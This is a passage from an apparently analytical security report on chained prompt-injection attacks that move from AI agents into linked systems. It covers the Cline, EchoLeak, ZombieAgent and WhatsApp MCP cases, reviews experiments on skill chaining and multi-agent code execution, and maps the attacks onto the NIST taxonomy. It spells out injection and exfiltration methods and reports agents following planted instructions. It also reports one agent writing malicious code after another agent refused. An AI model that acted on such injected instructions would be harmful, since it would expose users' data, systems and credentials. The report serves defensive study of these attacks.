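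The agent's job could read the code and write to issues but could not change the code, according to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026). However, it shared a cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time, with another job that published test versions of Cline every night. A program running in the agent's job could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then put altered ones in their place. The nightly job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code, which could then access the publishing credentials.

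Those credentials gave the same access as the ones for the main product, because two of the marketplaces that distribute Cline tie a credential to the publisher, and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, ties it to the package, which the test and main versions shared. The attack had also become more practical after November 2025, when GitHub switched from removing surplus cache files once a day to removing them as soon as a repository went over its limit. This let an attacker replace the files within minutes. A check of only the agent's own permissions would have missed both the credentials' reach and the cache change.

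Khan demonstrated the beginning of the chain. The evidence about the attacker comes from several places and is uneven.

| Step | What Khan tested | Evidence of a real attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title tells the agent to install a package | It worked in every attempt on a copy of Cline's repository | An archived issue of 28 January 2026 with such a title |
| The package's install script runs the attacker's program | It worked in the same tests | The package called a script that has since disappeared |
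| The program replaces files in the shared cache | Not tested on Cline, though Khan had used the method in other disclosures | Nightly jobs failed in a telltale way between 31 January and 3 February |
| The nightly job runs the altered files and exposes the credentials | Not tested | Somebody held a working npm credential on 17 February |
| The attacker publishes under Cline's name | Not tested | Version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program appeared on npm on 17 February |

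Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and wrote to Cline several more times without an answer. He published on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour. By then somebody else had already tried the attack. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used an AI tool and a public archive of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from twelve days before Khan's post. The issue's title closely resembled the tests Khan had run in a public copy of the repository. The account that opened the issue had a name that imitated GitHub's own automation, and Khan has denied that the account was his.

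On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline CLI. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline replaced the package after about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) cites the security firm StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads. A researcher at Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), considered the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the package did not start its background service. The same access would have allowed the attacker to install much more harmful software.

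The credential still worked because Cline had deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February, and the page it used to check showed no active tokens. The next day, Khan forwarded an anonymous message claiming that the stolen credentials were still valid, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all. Removing the agent closed the original way in, but the attacker could still use the stolen credential.

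It isn't certain that one person did all this. Bargury is highly confident that the same account was behind the injection, the theft and the publication, and thinks its owner was a bug hunter making a point. His archive evidence shows the attempt to inject the agent but not the theft of the token, and the scripts that might have shown the theft are gone. Khan is more cautious and calls the triage agent the most obvious route. The connection between the real injection attempt, the signs of a poisoned cache and the misused token is still an inference, but the three are consistent with each other, and another explanation would need a second leak of the same token at about the same time.

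### Data read as instruction, and borrowed authority

These two attacks passed from the AI component to linked systems in some of the same ways. Together with the cases below, they suggest five routes: data read as instructions, borrowed authority, output that another program executes or fetches, stored state that takes effect later, and messages between agents. A single step can use more than one route.

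In both attacks, the attacker first needed the model to treat data as an instruction. Each model did so, one with an email and the other with an issue title. The EchoLeak email was worded like a request to a colleague, whereas Khan's test title was worded like an error message from a tool, with advice on how to fix it. A filter trained to recognise one would not necessarily catch the other.

The instruction must then be carried out with someone's authority. In EchoLeak, this was the employee's right to read internal documents, which Copilot uses for every question. The Cline agent's important ability was leaving files where a more privileged job would pick them up. Nobody had granted this ability on purpose, so a list of the agent's permissions could miss it. Rizwan concludes that giving a model a shell while it processes untrusted text is equivalent to giving every GitHub user a shell.

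Willison and Bista's rule of thumb, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, would have stopped both attacks. A stranger who opens an issue has no right to run commands on Cline's machines, so the agent reading that issue would have had no right to run them either. The rule would have done little to limit the agent's usefulness to Cline, because an agent can sort and answer issues without a shell. It would limit Copilot more. Reddy and Gujral suggest answering from internal sources by default and including outside mail only when the user asks for it. An employee who wanted to compare a supplier's emailed offer with the company's budget would then have to ask for both, and the model's input would again contain the dangerous mixture of outside mail and internal data.

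### Output that another program executes or fetches

A model's output can do harm without looking like a command. Copilot only wrote an answer, but displaying it caused damage because the page loaded any images the answer contained. The Cline agent ran a command, but it was one that programmers type many times a day. The harmful code was in the package's install script, which ran automatically, so the model had no chance to inspect it.

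TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes tests by the security firm Salt Labs on Manus, an agent that users can connect to their Gmail account. Manus recognised a plainly written hidden prompt and warned the user. The researchers then sent a small piece of JavaScript in an unusual encoding. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to read it, but did so by running the code on a server. Only after that did it warn the user.

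The test showed that code delivered by email could be made to run, but not what an attacker could then have reached, because the code was a harmless statement. SC Media's *Researchers bypass AI agent protections with JavaScript obfuscation* reports that Meta has fixed the flaw through its bug bounty programme. A guardrail that reads text can't assess text that must be executed to be understood, so the decoding would have to happen somewhere with no access to anything valuable.

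### Stored state that acts later

Most systems store data, so an attacker can plant malicious content that does harm later. The altered files in Cline's cache were meant to stay there until the nightly job ran. The EchoLeak email sat in a mailbox until somebody asked the assistant a relevant question. An assistant's memory suits this kind of attack better than either, because the assistant reads it in every conversation.

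*ZombieAgent*, published by the security company Radware in January 2026, describes attacks of this kind on ChatGPT. OpenAI had added connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub, and a memory that carries information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI knew that the combination was risky, so it prevented ChatGPT from using its memory in a conversation that had already used a connector, and from opening an attacker's web address stored in memory.

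Radware's researcher, Zvika Babo, found that ChatGPT could still use the two features in the reverse order, reading its memory first and using a connector afterwards. In his demonstration, the user shares a file containing hidden instructions that make ChatGPT save two rules to its memory. The first is to look up a certain email from the attacker whenever the user sends a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The second is to save any sensitive information the user mentions. The web address is in the email rather than in the stored rules, so the ban on opening an address from memory does not apply. After the user has shared the file once, ChatGPT carries out the attacker's task before answering, even in new conversations.

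The data left through links, a route OpenAI had already tried to close. In ShadowLeak, an earlier attack by Radware, an agent added stolen data to the end of a link, much as in EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) explains that OpenAI responded by forbidding ChatGPT to alter the links it was given. Babo supplied a ready-made link for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening them one after another. ChatGPT followed the rule because it never altered a link, but the attacker could still extract the data by controlling which links it opened.

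Babo also changed a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice. This attack doesn't require sending any data out. In another version, ChatGPT sent the attacker addresses from the user's inbox, and the attacker's server, not ChatGPT, emailed the same attack to each address. The attack could spread through an organisation this way.

Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware's report describes only demonstrations. Its timeline mentions a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack but doesn't give the number of attempts. *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, claims that data theft had already occurred. Nothing in Radware's report supports this claim, and the entry's summary is labelled "AI generated".

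### Messages between agents

When several programs feed text to the same model, one of them can change how the model uses another. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, April 2025) demonstrated this with a coding assistant connected to two MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent. One was a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a tool that supplied a fact of the day.

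Every MCP server sends a description of its tools, and the agent places all the descriptions in the model's input. In one attack, a malicious server gave a harmless description until the user had approved it, then replaced it with one containing instructions for using WhatsApp. When the user next sent a message, the agent sent it to the attacker's number with the user's chat history attached. The agent never had to call the attacker's tool. Isolating the attacker's server would not have helped, because the attack only needed the server's text to reach the model. The user had to confirm the message, but the confirmation window showed an ordinary greeting, and the chat history was out of sight to the right.

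In a second experiment, the attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message without using a hostile server. The agent leaked the user's contacts when it used the messaging tool. The researchers found this attack harder and had to make the message look like part of the data that the WhatsApp server returns. They suspected that models give less weight to a tool's results than to its description. If so, the hostile server in the first experiment was dangerous partly because the user had approved it.

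In both WhatsApp experiments, a single model read everything, but an attack can also pass between agents. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), a Russian news report from October, describes attacks that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the security company Rapid7 and the US federal government, among others. One agent reads a hostile instruction and passes it to the next agent as an ordinary task. The second agent accepts the task because it comes from inside the system, although it might have refused the same request from an outside source.

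In some of these attacks, the last agent made a server send requests to internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases had a flaw that allowed this, rated 8 out of 10 for severity, because its web client followed redirects without properly checking whether they led to an internal address. Google has since restricted the addresses the client can contact. Rapid7 fixed a much milder flaw, rated 2.7, in September. Google's flaw resembles the last step of EchoLeak, in which a trusted service fetched an address on an attacker's behalf, except that in Google's case the request went to an internal address.

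Mohiuddin calls his attacks "protocol pivoting". Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that they are essentially a kind of prompt injection. Vervier is right that the instruction gets in through prompt injection, but that label doesn't identify what the owner of the second agent can repair. The second agent decided what to accept based on who sent the message. Its owner can change this rule, or the web client behind the agent, even if the first agent remains as easy to inject.

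### Which of these attacks have happened?

Of these cases, only Cline is documented to have affected people outside a test. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, ZombieAgent, the Manus flaw, the WhatsApp attacks and Mohiuddin's chains, and there is no good evidence that criminals used any of them first.

This may be changing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against agents. In TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the firm Forever Security claims it found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer that told coding agents to install malware and hand over login tokens. The firm says it stopped the attack before any serious damage but could not establish how the file got there. Because this is one company's unconfirmed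 account of one machine, it should count only as a possible second case.

These attacks may be more common than the few confirmed cases suggest, because some would leave the victim very little to find. Copilot did not mention the hostile email, and in the main version of ZombieAgent the data left from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's own security tools could not see it. Microsoft and OpenAI could search their own logs, but outsiders cannot check the results. The Cline attack left public evidence. npm showed the unauthorised version to everyone, GitHub's job records were open, and an independent archive had kept the issue that somebody deleted. Similar attacks on private systems could have gone unnoticed, so the known incidents may be a poor guide to where attacks have happened.

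## How often do chained attacks succeed in experiments?

A chained attack succeeds only if every step does, so longer chains are generally less likely to succeed. If an attack has five independent steps that each work 80% of the time, the whole chain works with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. An attacker who can retry the whole chain is much more likely to succeed. Ten independent tries all fail with probability (1 − 0.33)¹⁰, or about 0.02, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.98.

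If a defender cuts one step's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2, a single try at the whole chain works with probability 0.08, but the attacker still has a 0.57 chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Unlike the complete block that Hutchins and colleagues had in mind, weakening a step mostly slows the attacker, unless the defender also limits the number of tries.

The steps in a real attack affect each other, so the probability of completing the chain is the product of each step's probability given that the earlier ones succeeded. These conditional probabilities can differ a lot from those for the steps alone. In EchoLeak, the wording of one email had to pass the filter (E1), match the employee's question (E2) and persuade the model (E3), so a change that helped with one step could hurt another. The results of repeated tries are also linked. If a third of assistants always fall for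 an attack and the rest never do, one try succeeds a third of the time, and ten tries against the same assistant do no better. An attacker who can repeat just the failed step, with up to three tries at each, completes the five-step chain with probability (1 − 0.2³)⁵, or 0.96, compared with 0.70 for three tries at the whole chain.

Under any of these assumptions, adding a step to a chain can't make it more likely to succeed, because everything that had to work before still has to work. A chain can still succeed more often than a single-step attack if dividing the goal makes the parts easier, for example when a model refuses a whole request but complies with each part. To show this, an experiment has to compare the chain with a single-step attack on the same goal.

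### Composed and chained attacks on two designs

Few experiments combine attacks on the model with ordinary software attacks. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) did so with six techniques: direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, denial of service, unauthorised tools, interception of the traffic between agent and tools, and JSON injection, which inserts extra fields into the structured text that carries a tool's parameters.

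A simple attack in their scheme uses one technique on one part of the agent. A composed attack uses one technique to change the state of the system so that another can exploit it. In their example, an injected prompt tells an agent to disable input validation, and JSON injection then supplies parameters that validation would have stopped. A chained attack moves through the agent along its normal flow of work, which Gasmi and colleagues draw as a graph with five nodes:

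- input (the user's prompt)
- configuration (the system prompt and the set of tools)
- execution (the function the agent calls, and its parameters)
- output (what the tool returns)
- response (the answer to the user)

In a chained attack, each attack must compromise its node before the next can begin. In one invented bank fraud, the attacker sends a prompt that announces maintenance and switches off security, adds a false "emergency transfer" tool, sets its parameters to an enormous sum, and forges an output saying that the bank authorised the transfer. Chained attacks differ from composed attacks, which also have stages, because they move through several parts of the agent.

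The researchers ran these attacks against two ways of connecting a model to tools. With Function Calling, the developer puts the tool definitions into the request to the model, and the tools run in the same security context as the agent. With MCP, the tools run on a separate server. The rest of the set-up was the same for both: default settings, finance and healthcare tools, and seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7. Of the 3,250 tests, 40% were simple attacks, 30% composed and 30% chained. DeepSeek-R1 judged the outcomes, and its agreement with human experts on a sample of 300 scored 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

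| Attack | Function Calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 56% | 60% |
| Composed | 70% | 51.32% |
| Chained, from one step to five | 35% to 95% (on Azure) | 51% to 91% (on AWS) |

Combining two attack techniques worked better than using one against Function Calling, but worse against MCP. Gasmi and colleagues attribute this to the separation between client and server. Denial-of-service attacks never succeeded alone, because the cloud providers' protections caught them, but some succeeded when placed inside an injected prompt. The paper gives no success rate for this combination.

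The results for chained attacks are hard to accept as they stand. Gasmi and colleagues define a chain's success as the product of its steps' conditional probabilities. If the longer chains begin with the one-step attacks, a chain whose first step works 35% of the time cannot succeed more often than that. A five-step chain that succeeds 95% of the time needs steps that each work about 99% of the time, but most of the simple attacks worked about half the time. The longer chains may have been different attacks, or the judge may have accepted chains that only partly worked, but the paper doesn't explain. Refusals on Azure's Function Calling fell from 50% to 32% as chains grew, so the model may have become more compliant at later steps, but adding steps still cannot raise the product of their probabilities.

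Some of the paper's other figures are also inconsistent. Simple attacks succeed 56% and 60% of the time in one part of the paper, but 45.3% and 38.7% in another. The overall rates, 73.5% for Function Calling and 62.59% for MCP, appear to be unweighted averages of the rates for attacks on the model and attacks on the software, so they don't account for how many tests of each type were run. An attacker who can intercept an agent's traffic also already has substantial access before the first step. The distinction between composed and chained attacks is useful, but the abstract's 91–96% success rate for chained attacks is not a sound estimate of how often a five-step attack would work.

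### A false approval passed between skills

*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better comparison, on recent models. A skill is a reusable package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, and anyone can share one through public repositories. For example, a user might ask for a summary of some files and want the originals kept. A hostile skill has the agent write in a progress record that the summary is finished, which is true, and that a source file is approved for cleanup, which is false. A later skill contains an instruction to act on the record, so the agent delivers a good summary but also deletes the file.

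Dong and colleagues had software generate such chains and revise them after trial runs. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's goal, which was to delete a file, send data out, run an outside script or write false content. Across six models, 512 of 690 attempts succeeded (74.2%), and the success rate was at least 54.8% for every combination of model and goal. They also tried simpler versions of the same attacks on two of the models.

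| Version of the attack | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| Full chain, but the record denies approval | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| All the instructions in one skill | 17.4% | 10.4% |
| The goal stated directly in one skill | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The gaps are too large to be due to chance, with 115 attempts per model in each row, but their cause is less certain. Merging the skills also removed the written record, so that comparison changes two things at once. The full chain was also tuned in trial runs, while the simpler versions apparently weren't tuned separately. The false approval clearly mattered, although more than a quarter of the attempts on GPT-5.4 succeeded even when the action was recorded as unauthorised.

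Dong and colleagues also prove a limit on what an agent can learn from such a record. An agent that decides from the record and its immediate context alone can make two mistakes, allowing a forbidden action or refusing a permitted one. The probabilities of these mistakes satisfy

false allows + false refusals ≥ 1 − TV

where TV (total variation distance) measures how much the agent's view differs between users who permit the action and users who forbid it. TV is 0 if the two views look the same and 1 if they never overlap. When they look the same, the two error probabilities add up to 1. The agent can avoid every false allow by refusing everything, but it then refuses every legitimate action as well. To do better it has to go back to the user's original request.

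The researchers tried a prompt that asks the agent to do this. It lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 from 84.3% to 59.1%, but the share of checks passed on ordinary tasks also fell, from 86.7% to 56.3%.

Using more skills did not consistently help the attacker. On GPT-5.4, attacks that wrote false content succeeded 90.3% of the time with four skills, but only 45.2% with a fifth that just added another handoff. The drop is consistent with the extra handoff adding a chance of failure without helping the attack.

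One of their attacks does its damage through repetition, by keeping the agent working for as long as possible. The record marks a unit of work as complete and includes a proposal to start another. In the simplest version of their model of token use, each pass uses *c* tokens and the agent starts again with probability *q*, so the expected total is *c* / (1 − *q*) tokens. If *q* is 0.9, the agent makes ten passes on average. In the experiments, average token use rose to between 2.2 times the normal level (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 36.39 times (Kimi K2.6). Kimi passed 77.0% of the checks on its original tasks with or without the attack, so anyone inspecting only the finished work would have missed the attack.

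### Requests that look harmless one at a time

In *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is the user or someone with access to the user's account. For example, the attacker asks an agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to delete all ZIP files. Each request seems routine, but the last one destroys the only copy. Li and colleagues generated 483 chains of two to six tool calls and tested them on eight models. With up to three tries at the final request, the attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average.

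This figure is the success rate of the last step, not of the whole chain. The researchers wrote the earlier requests, and the agent's cooperation with them, in advance and presented them to the agent as the conversation so far. Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could forge such a history, for instance through software that accepts old message logs. An attacker who can't would need a live agent to carry out the earlier steps too, though these look innocent and probably succeed often.

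The study's baseline was a single request for the final goal, without the history. On 390 of the cases, this succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. The history probably helped, but so did the extra tries, because the full attack got up to three and the single request got one. Across all eight models, the average success rate rose from 80.0% on the first try to 91.2% by the third. The high baseline also suggests that many of the final requests were not very alarming by themselves.

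In those tests, the attacker knew in advance what data and tools the agent had. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with a real file system and web browser connected through MCP, where the attacker had to discover the contents. Prepared chains again did better, succeeding 35.5% of the time compared with 12.5% for improvised attacks, but with only 32 matched tasks, the difference is about seven successes.

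Defences also helped less when attackers had more tries. A prompt that made GPT-4.1 weigh harms against benefits before using a tool cut the attack success rate on the first try from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third try the rate was back to 86.7%. *AgentLAB* (2026) likewise reports that success rises with the number of turns, and that the success rate for planting a hostile task in Qwen-3's work levelled off near 90% by the third turn. Each extra turn gives the attacker another step and another chance, so results like these can't show which of the two helped.

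### When one agent passes work to another

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, assigns work to several others. In the basic version, an agent opens a file and finds a false error message claiming that the file must be run before it can be read. The agent reports the error, and the orchestrator tells a code-running agent to run the file. The code opens a reverse shell, a connection that gives the attacker remote control of the machine. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov distinguish this from indirect prompt injection, although it fits the definition used here.

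The attack worked 45% to 64% of the time when it started from a hostile web page, averaged over models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation. The paper seems to have swapped some of these averages with those for local files, because its model-by-model rates for the AutoGen framework average 67% to 77% for web pages. Older injection templates succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, but they are a weak baseline because they differed from the attack in wording as well as structure. The attack's false error message may simply be more persuasive.

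Comparing versions of the new attack gives better evidence about staging. A single web page containing both the false error and the hostile code worked 19% to 22% of the time on AutoGen. Adding a stage, in which the page sent the agent to download a second file that then triggered the code, worked much better, whichever set of averages is correct. However, success was usually lower when the attacker wanted the agents to collect personal data and send it out than when the goal was a reverse shell. With GPT-4o in every role on the CrewAI framework, the web version worked 62% of the time for the reverse shell and 27% for the data theft. Triedman and colleagues think this was probably because the data theft took more steps.

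A system of agents can also retry a step that one agent refuses, so a refusal stops a chain only if no other agent can do the same job. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote it instead, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 18 models install malware, to test whether models follow commands from other agents more readily than those from users or documents. Seventeen installed it after a direct request, 15 after reading a poisoned document and all 18 when another agent passed on the command. But a model counted as vulnerable if at least one of up to 18 tries worked. With 18 independent tries, a model that complied 15% of the time would have a 95% chance of counting as vulnerable. The success rates of individual prompts are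 more informative. The best prompt in a poisoned document succeeded 77.8% of the time, and the best one passed through another agent succeeded every time.

These agents could use a full command line. The researchers then gave three of the models a tool that could only ping an address, which checks whether a machine responds. The direct request and the poisoned document still worked, because the model copied a second command that the attacker had placed after the address. The route through another agent failed on all three models, because the receiving agent kept only the address. That route worked again when the tool was *find*, a search program with an option for running commands. An extra agent can therefore block an attack or pass it on, depending on what its tools accept.

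### From a web page to the user's computer

Computer-use agents work through the ordinary screen, so they can reach both the web and the operating system. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) contains 864 tests, which combine nine ordinary tasks with 24 attack goals and four variations in wording. In each test, the attacker can write only in a forum, a chat or a shared file, and the harm occurs on the user's machine. In some, the agent also sends local files out through the web.

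Many of these tests begin with the hostile text already on screen, so that an agent doesn't appear safe just because it can't find the page. Under these conditions, the attack succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet 42.9% of the time and against OpenAI's Operator 7.6% of the time. The researchers also recorded attempts separately from successes. The highest success rate for any agent was 66.2%, but the highest attempt rate was 92.5%, so some agents tried to follow the attacker's instructions but weren't skilled enough to finish them.

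A more capable agent may complete more of an attack's steps, but stronger defences against injection can lower the success rate. In tests that included finding the page, the attack success rate was 83% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% for the later Opus 4.6, which has stronger defences. The tests vary the wording of the task and the attack but not the number of steps, so they show that cross-system attacks can succeed but not whether crossing systems makes success more likely.

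*AgentRedBench* (2026) tested attacks chained across pairs of connected services. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no guardrail, the attacks succeeded within three tries in 34 of 50 scenarios (68%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 80%). A guardrail trained only on single-service attacks detected 88.2% of the hostile texts in these chains, compared with 99.2% in single-service tests. It raised no false alarms on 192 harmless texts.

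### Do chains beat single attacks?

The published success rates measure different things, and a higher number in one study does not mean a more dangerous attack than in another.

| Experiment | What counts as success | Simpler attack for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gasmi and colleagues | A model judges the outcome | Simple attacks, with inconsistent figures |
| Dong and colleagues | The unwanted action occurs | The same goal in one skill |
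| Li and colleagues | A model judges that the final step is complete, within three tries | The final request alone, with one try |
| Triedman and colleagues | The hostile code reaches the point of execution | Older injections, and a single-page version |
| Lupinacci and colleagues | The malware runs at least once in up to 18 tries | A direct request and a poisoned document |
| Liao and colleagues | The harmful task is complete | No variation in the number of steps |

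Experiments show that an attacker can gain by splitting up a request that a model would refuse if asked directly. Dong and colleagues provide the strongest evidence because they used the same goals and success checks throughout and found a very large gap on two current models. The results of Li and colleagues and the two-stage web page also support this. But none of these research teams describes putting as much effort into the best single attack as into the chain, so the advantage over a skilled attacker's single attack may be smaller than these results suggest.

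The evidence doesn't show that longer chains succeed more often. The success rate fell when a chain included an empty fifth skill, when a data theft took more steps, and when an attack passed through an agent with a narrow tool. Only Gasmi and colleagues' figures for chained attacks, which are doubtful, suggest that the success rate rises steadily with length.

The evidence is weakest for multi-vector attacks. Most of these experiments repeat or spread out one kind of method, usually some form of injected text. Gasmi and colleagues combined different methods, but their numbers are the least reliable. Cascade multiplied separately measured rates instead of running its whole chain. Some cross-system attacks, though, can't be carried out as a single attack. EchoLeak, for example, needed both the injected email and the permitted service in E5.

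## How does the NIST taxonomy classify an attack that crosses systems?

The NIST taxonomy has a number for the injected email in EchoLeak but none for the web service that fetched an outside address. NIST published the current final edition, AI 100-2e2025, in March 2025. The taxonomy sorts attacks along five axes and numbers the main attack types in an index.

### Five axes and a numbered index

The table below lists the five axes. Vassilev and colleagues finished the taxonomy before EchoLeak became public, so the last column gives this report's own classification of the attack, based on their definitions.

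| Axis | Main values for generative AI | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| System type | Predictive or generative | Generative, with a predictive filter in front |
| Life-cycle stage | Training or deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Availability, integrity, privacy or misuse | Privacy, plus an integrity violation to hide the source |
| Capability | Control of the training data, the model or a resource the model reads; query access | Control of one resource, the email |
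| Knowledge | White-box (full), gray-box (partial) or black-box (little or none) | Black-box |

The taxonomy's first axis, which is also its main division, separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or forecasts values, from generative AI, which produces content such as text. As a product, Copilot falls on both sides. It is generative, but the filter in front of it sorts text into hostile and harmless, which is a predictive task even if a language model does it.

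An attack on availability stops other people from using the system, and an attack on integrity makes it produce what the attacker wants. A privacy attack obtains restricted information. The fourth goal, misuse, applies only to generative AI and means getting around the owner's limits on the system's output. EchoLeak is mainly a privacy attack, but its email also told Copilot not to mention the email, and Vassilev and colleagues count hiding a source from the user as an integrity violation.

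The capability axis describes what the attacker must control for the attack to work. In EchoLeak this was a single email, and the attacker didn't need query access. The knowledge axis describes what the attacker knows about the model's training data, architecture and parameters. The researchers did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so "black-box" is a fair description. But they needed to know that a Teams service would fetch outside addresses, which the three levels of knowledge do not cover.

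Every number in the index begins with NISTAML, and the next two digits give the category: 01 for availability, 02 for integrity, 03 for privacy, 04 for misuse and 05 for supply-chain attacks. The first four are attacker goals, but the fifth is the attacker's point of entry. Model poisoning has a different number in each category that lists it (.011, .026 and .051), but most attack types that appear in several categories keep a single number. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, a number from the availability series, and the index lists it under availability, integrity and privacy. Direct prompt injection, NISTAML.018, appears under all four goals. An analyst therefore can't identify the harm an injection did from its number alone, and has to record the goal as well.

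The index also omits two numbers that appear in the text: NISTAML.016, for availability attacks that use indirect injection, and NISTAML.017, for injected instructions that keep the model busy with a long task. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on page x, where these two numbers would belong.

### Which steps of EchoLeak get a number?

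Only E3, the step in which the model follows the email and selects private data, fits the numbered classes without much argument.

| Step | Closest match in the taxonomy | Number |
|---|---|---|
| E1: the email passes the injection filter | "Injection hiding", or evasion of a predictive model | None for hiding; .022 for evasion |
| E2: the assistant retrieves it | Control of a resource the model reads | Part of .015 |
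| E3: the model follows it and selects private data | Indirect prompt injection, and compromising connected resources | .015 and .039 |
| E4: the output carries the data in a link | Unsafe handling of the model's output | None of its own |
| E5: a permitted service fetches the link | A request that carries data to the attacker's address | None of its own |

In E3, a third party puts instructions in material that the model reads, which fits Vassilev and colleagues' definition of indirect prompt injection. The result falls under "Compromising connected resources" (.039), which means using an injection to leak private information from restricted resources that the system can access. One of their examples is a mail assistant that forwards certain emails to the attacker.

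An analyst could classify E1 in two ways. The taxonomy mentions a technique called "injection hiding" and gives examples such as putting the text in an invisible part of a page or encoding it. The EchoLeak email did neither, since its instructions were in plain language and only appeared to be meant for the employee. The examples are not a complete list, so the email may still qualify as injection hiding, but the taxonomy doesn't give that technique a number.

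The other way is to treat the filter as a separate target. An input designed to make a trained classifier give the wrong label is an evasion attack (.022). Vassilev and colleagues describe such an input as similar to an original sample that the classifier would have labeled differently. Here the original would be a blunt version of the same instructions. This reading stretches the definition a little, since the reworded email may not have closely resembled the blunt one, but it is more useful because it identifies the component that failed. But it also splits EchoLeak between the predictive and generative halves of the index, and nothing in the classification shows that the evasion made the injection possible.

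The number for indirect injection covers only part of E2. To get the model to read the planted text, the EchoLeak researchers had to divide their email into sections so that it would match many possible questions, and the number doesn't cover that step. The nearest technique is knowledge base poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a retrieval system to control its answers. Vassilev and colleagues mention Phantom, a method for crafting a single document that can serve several hostile purposes. They also describe injected triggers that still work after the retriever has split and filtered a text. Both techniques appear under integrity without a number.

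Vassilev and colleagues describe a close match for E4 in their account of how developers deploy generative models. They warn that software may use a model's output to fill part of a web page, as the Copilot page did when it loaded the image, or to build a command that runs without human supervision. But they present this output handling as a common practice that exposes systems to attack, not a class of attack. They also mention, under "leaking information from user interactions" (.036), that attackers may be able to exploit the display of Markdown images. The main example there is a model that persuades users to reveal their names, so an analyst looking for the EchoLeak image might not think to look there.

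The passage on connected resources comes closest to E5. It describes injections that make a model send a user's uploaded data to an address the attacker controls. In EchoLeak the request reached that address through Teams. The company could have prevented this by correcting the list of permitted addresses. That fix is ordinary web security, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to other taxonomies.

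The link and the fetch therefore have no attack class of their own, although the taxonomy describes similar events. The filter bypass has no class of its own only if the analyst treats the filter as part of the assistant. Most analysts would probably record the whole attack as .015 and .039 under privacy, and some would add .022.

### Harm to a linked system

The index lists "compromising connected resources" only under privacy, and its definition covers only leaks, although the title could describe any harm to a linked system. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant delete rows from a database. An analyst can record an indirect injection under integrity or availability, but has no index number for recording that the harm was to the database and not to the assistant.

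Vassilev and colleagues give two examples of this kind of harm. A user who attacks an agent directly might get it to run SQL queries and compromise the system behind it, and an injected agent might carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. They classify the second case under "misaligned outputs" (.027), which is an odd name for a deleted record because the assistant's reply may have been exactly what the user expected.

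The Cline case shows a similar problem with supply-chain attacks. If the attacker did get in through the issue title, that step was an indirect injection (.015). The remaining steps used an install script, a shared cache and a stolen publishing credential. The result was a supply-chain compromise, but the only entry in the index's supply-chain category is model poisoning (.051). The text also discusses data poisoning there, but limits the subject to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. Nobody poisoned a model or a dataset at Cline, so filing the case under that category because of its name would misdescribe the attack.

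The boundary is less firm in practice. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of slides from a conference on software supply chains, assigns flaws in the platform beneath a model to other standards, but later slides discuss "model delivery attacks" under the heading of adversarial machine learning. Some file formats for sharing models allow code to run when a user loads the file, and the slides cite two entries in the CVE register for this. Such an attack does not depend on the model's statistics, so it would be hard to assign it a number in the 2025 index, even though the taxonomy's lead author included it in the talk.

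### Where the taxonomy mentions chains

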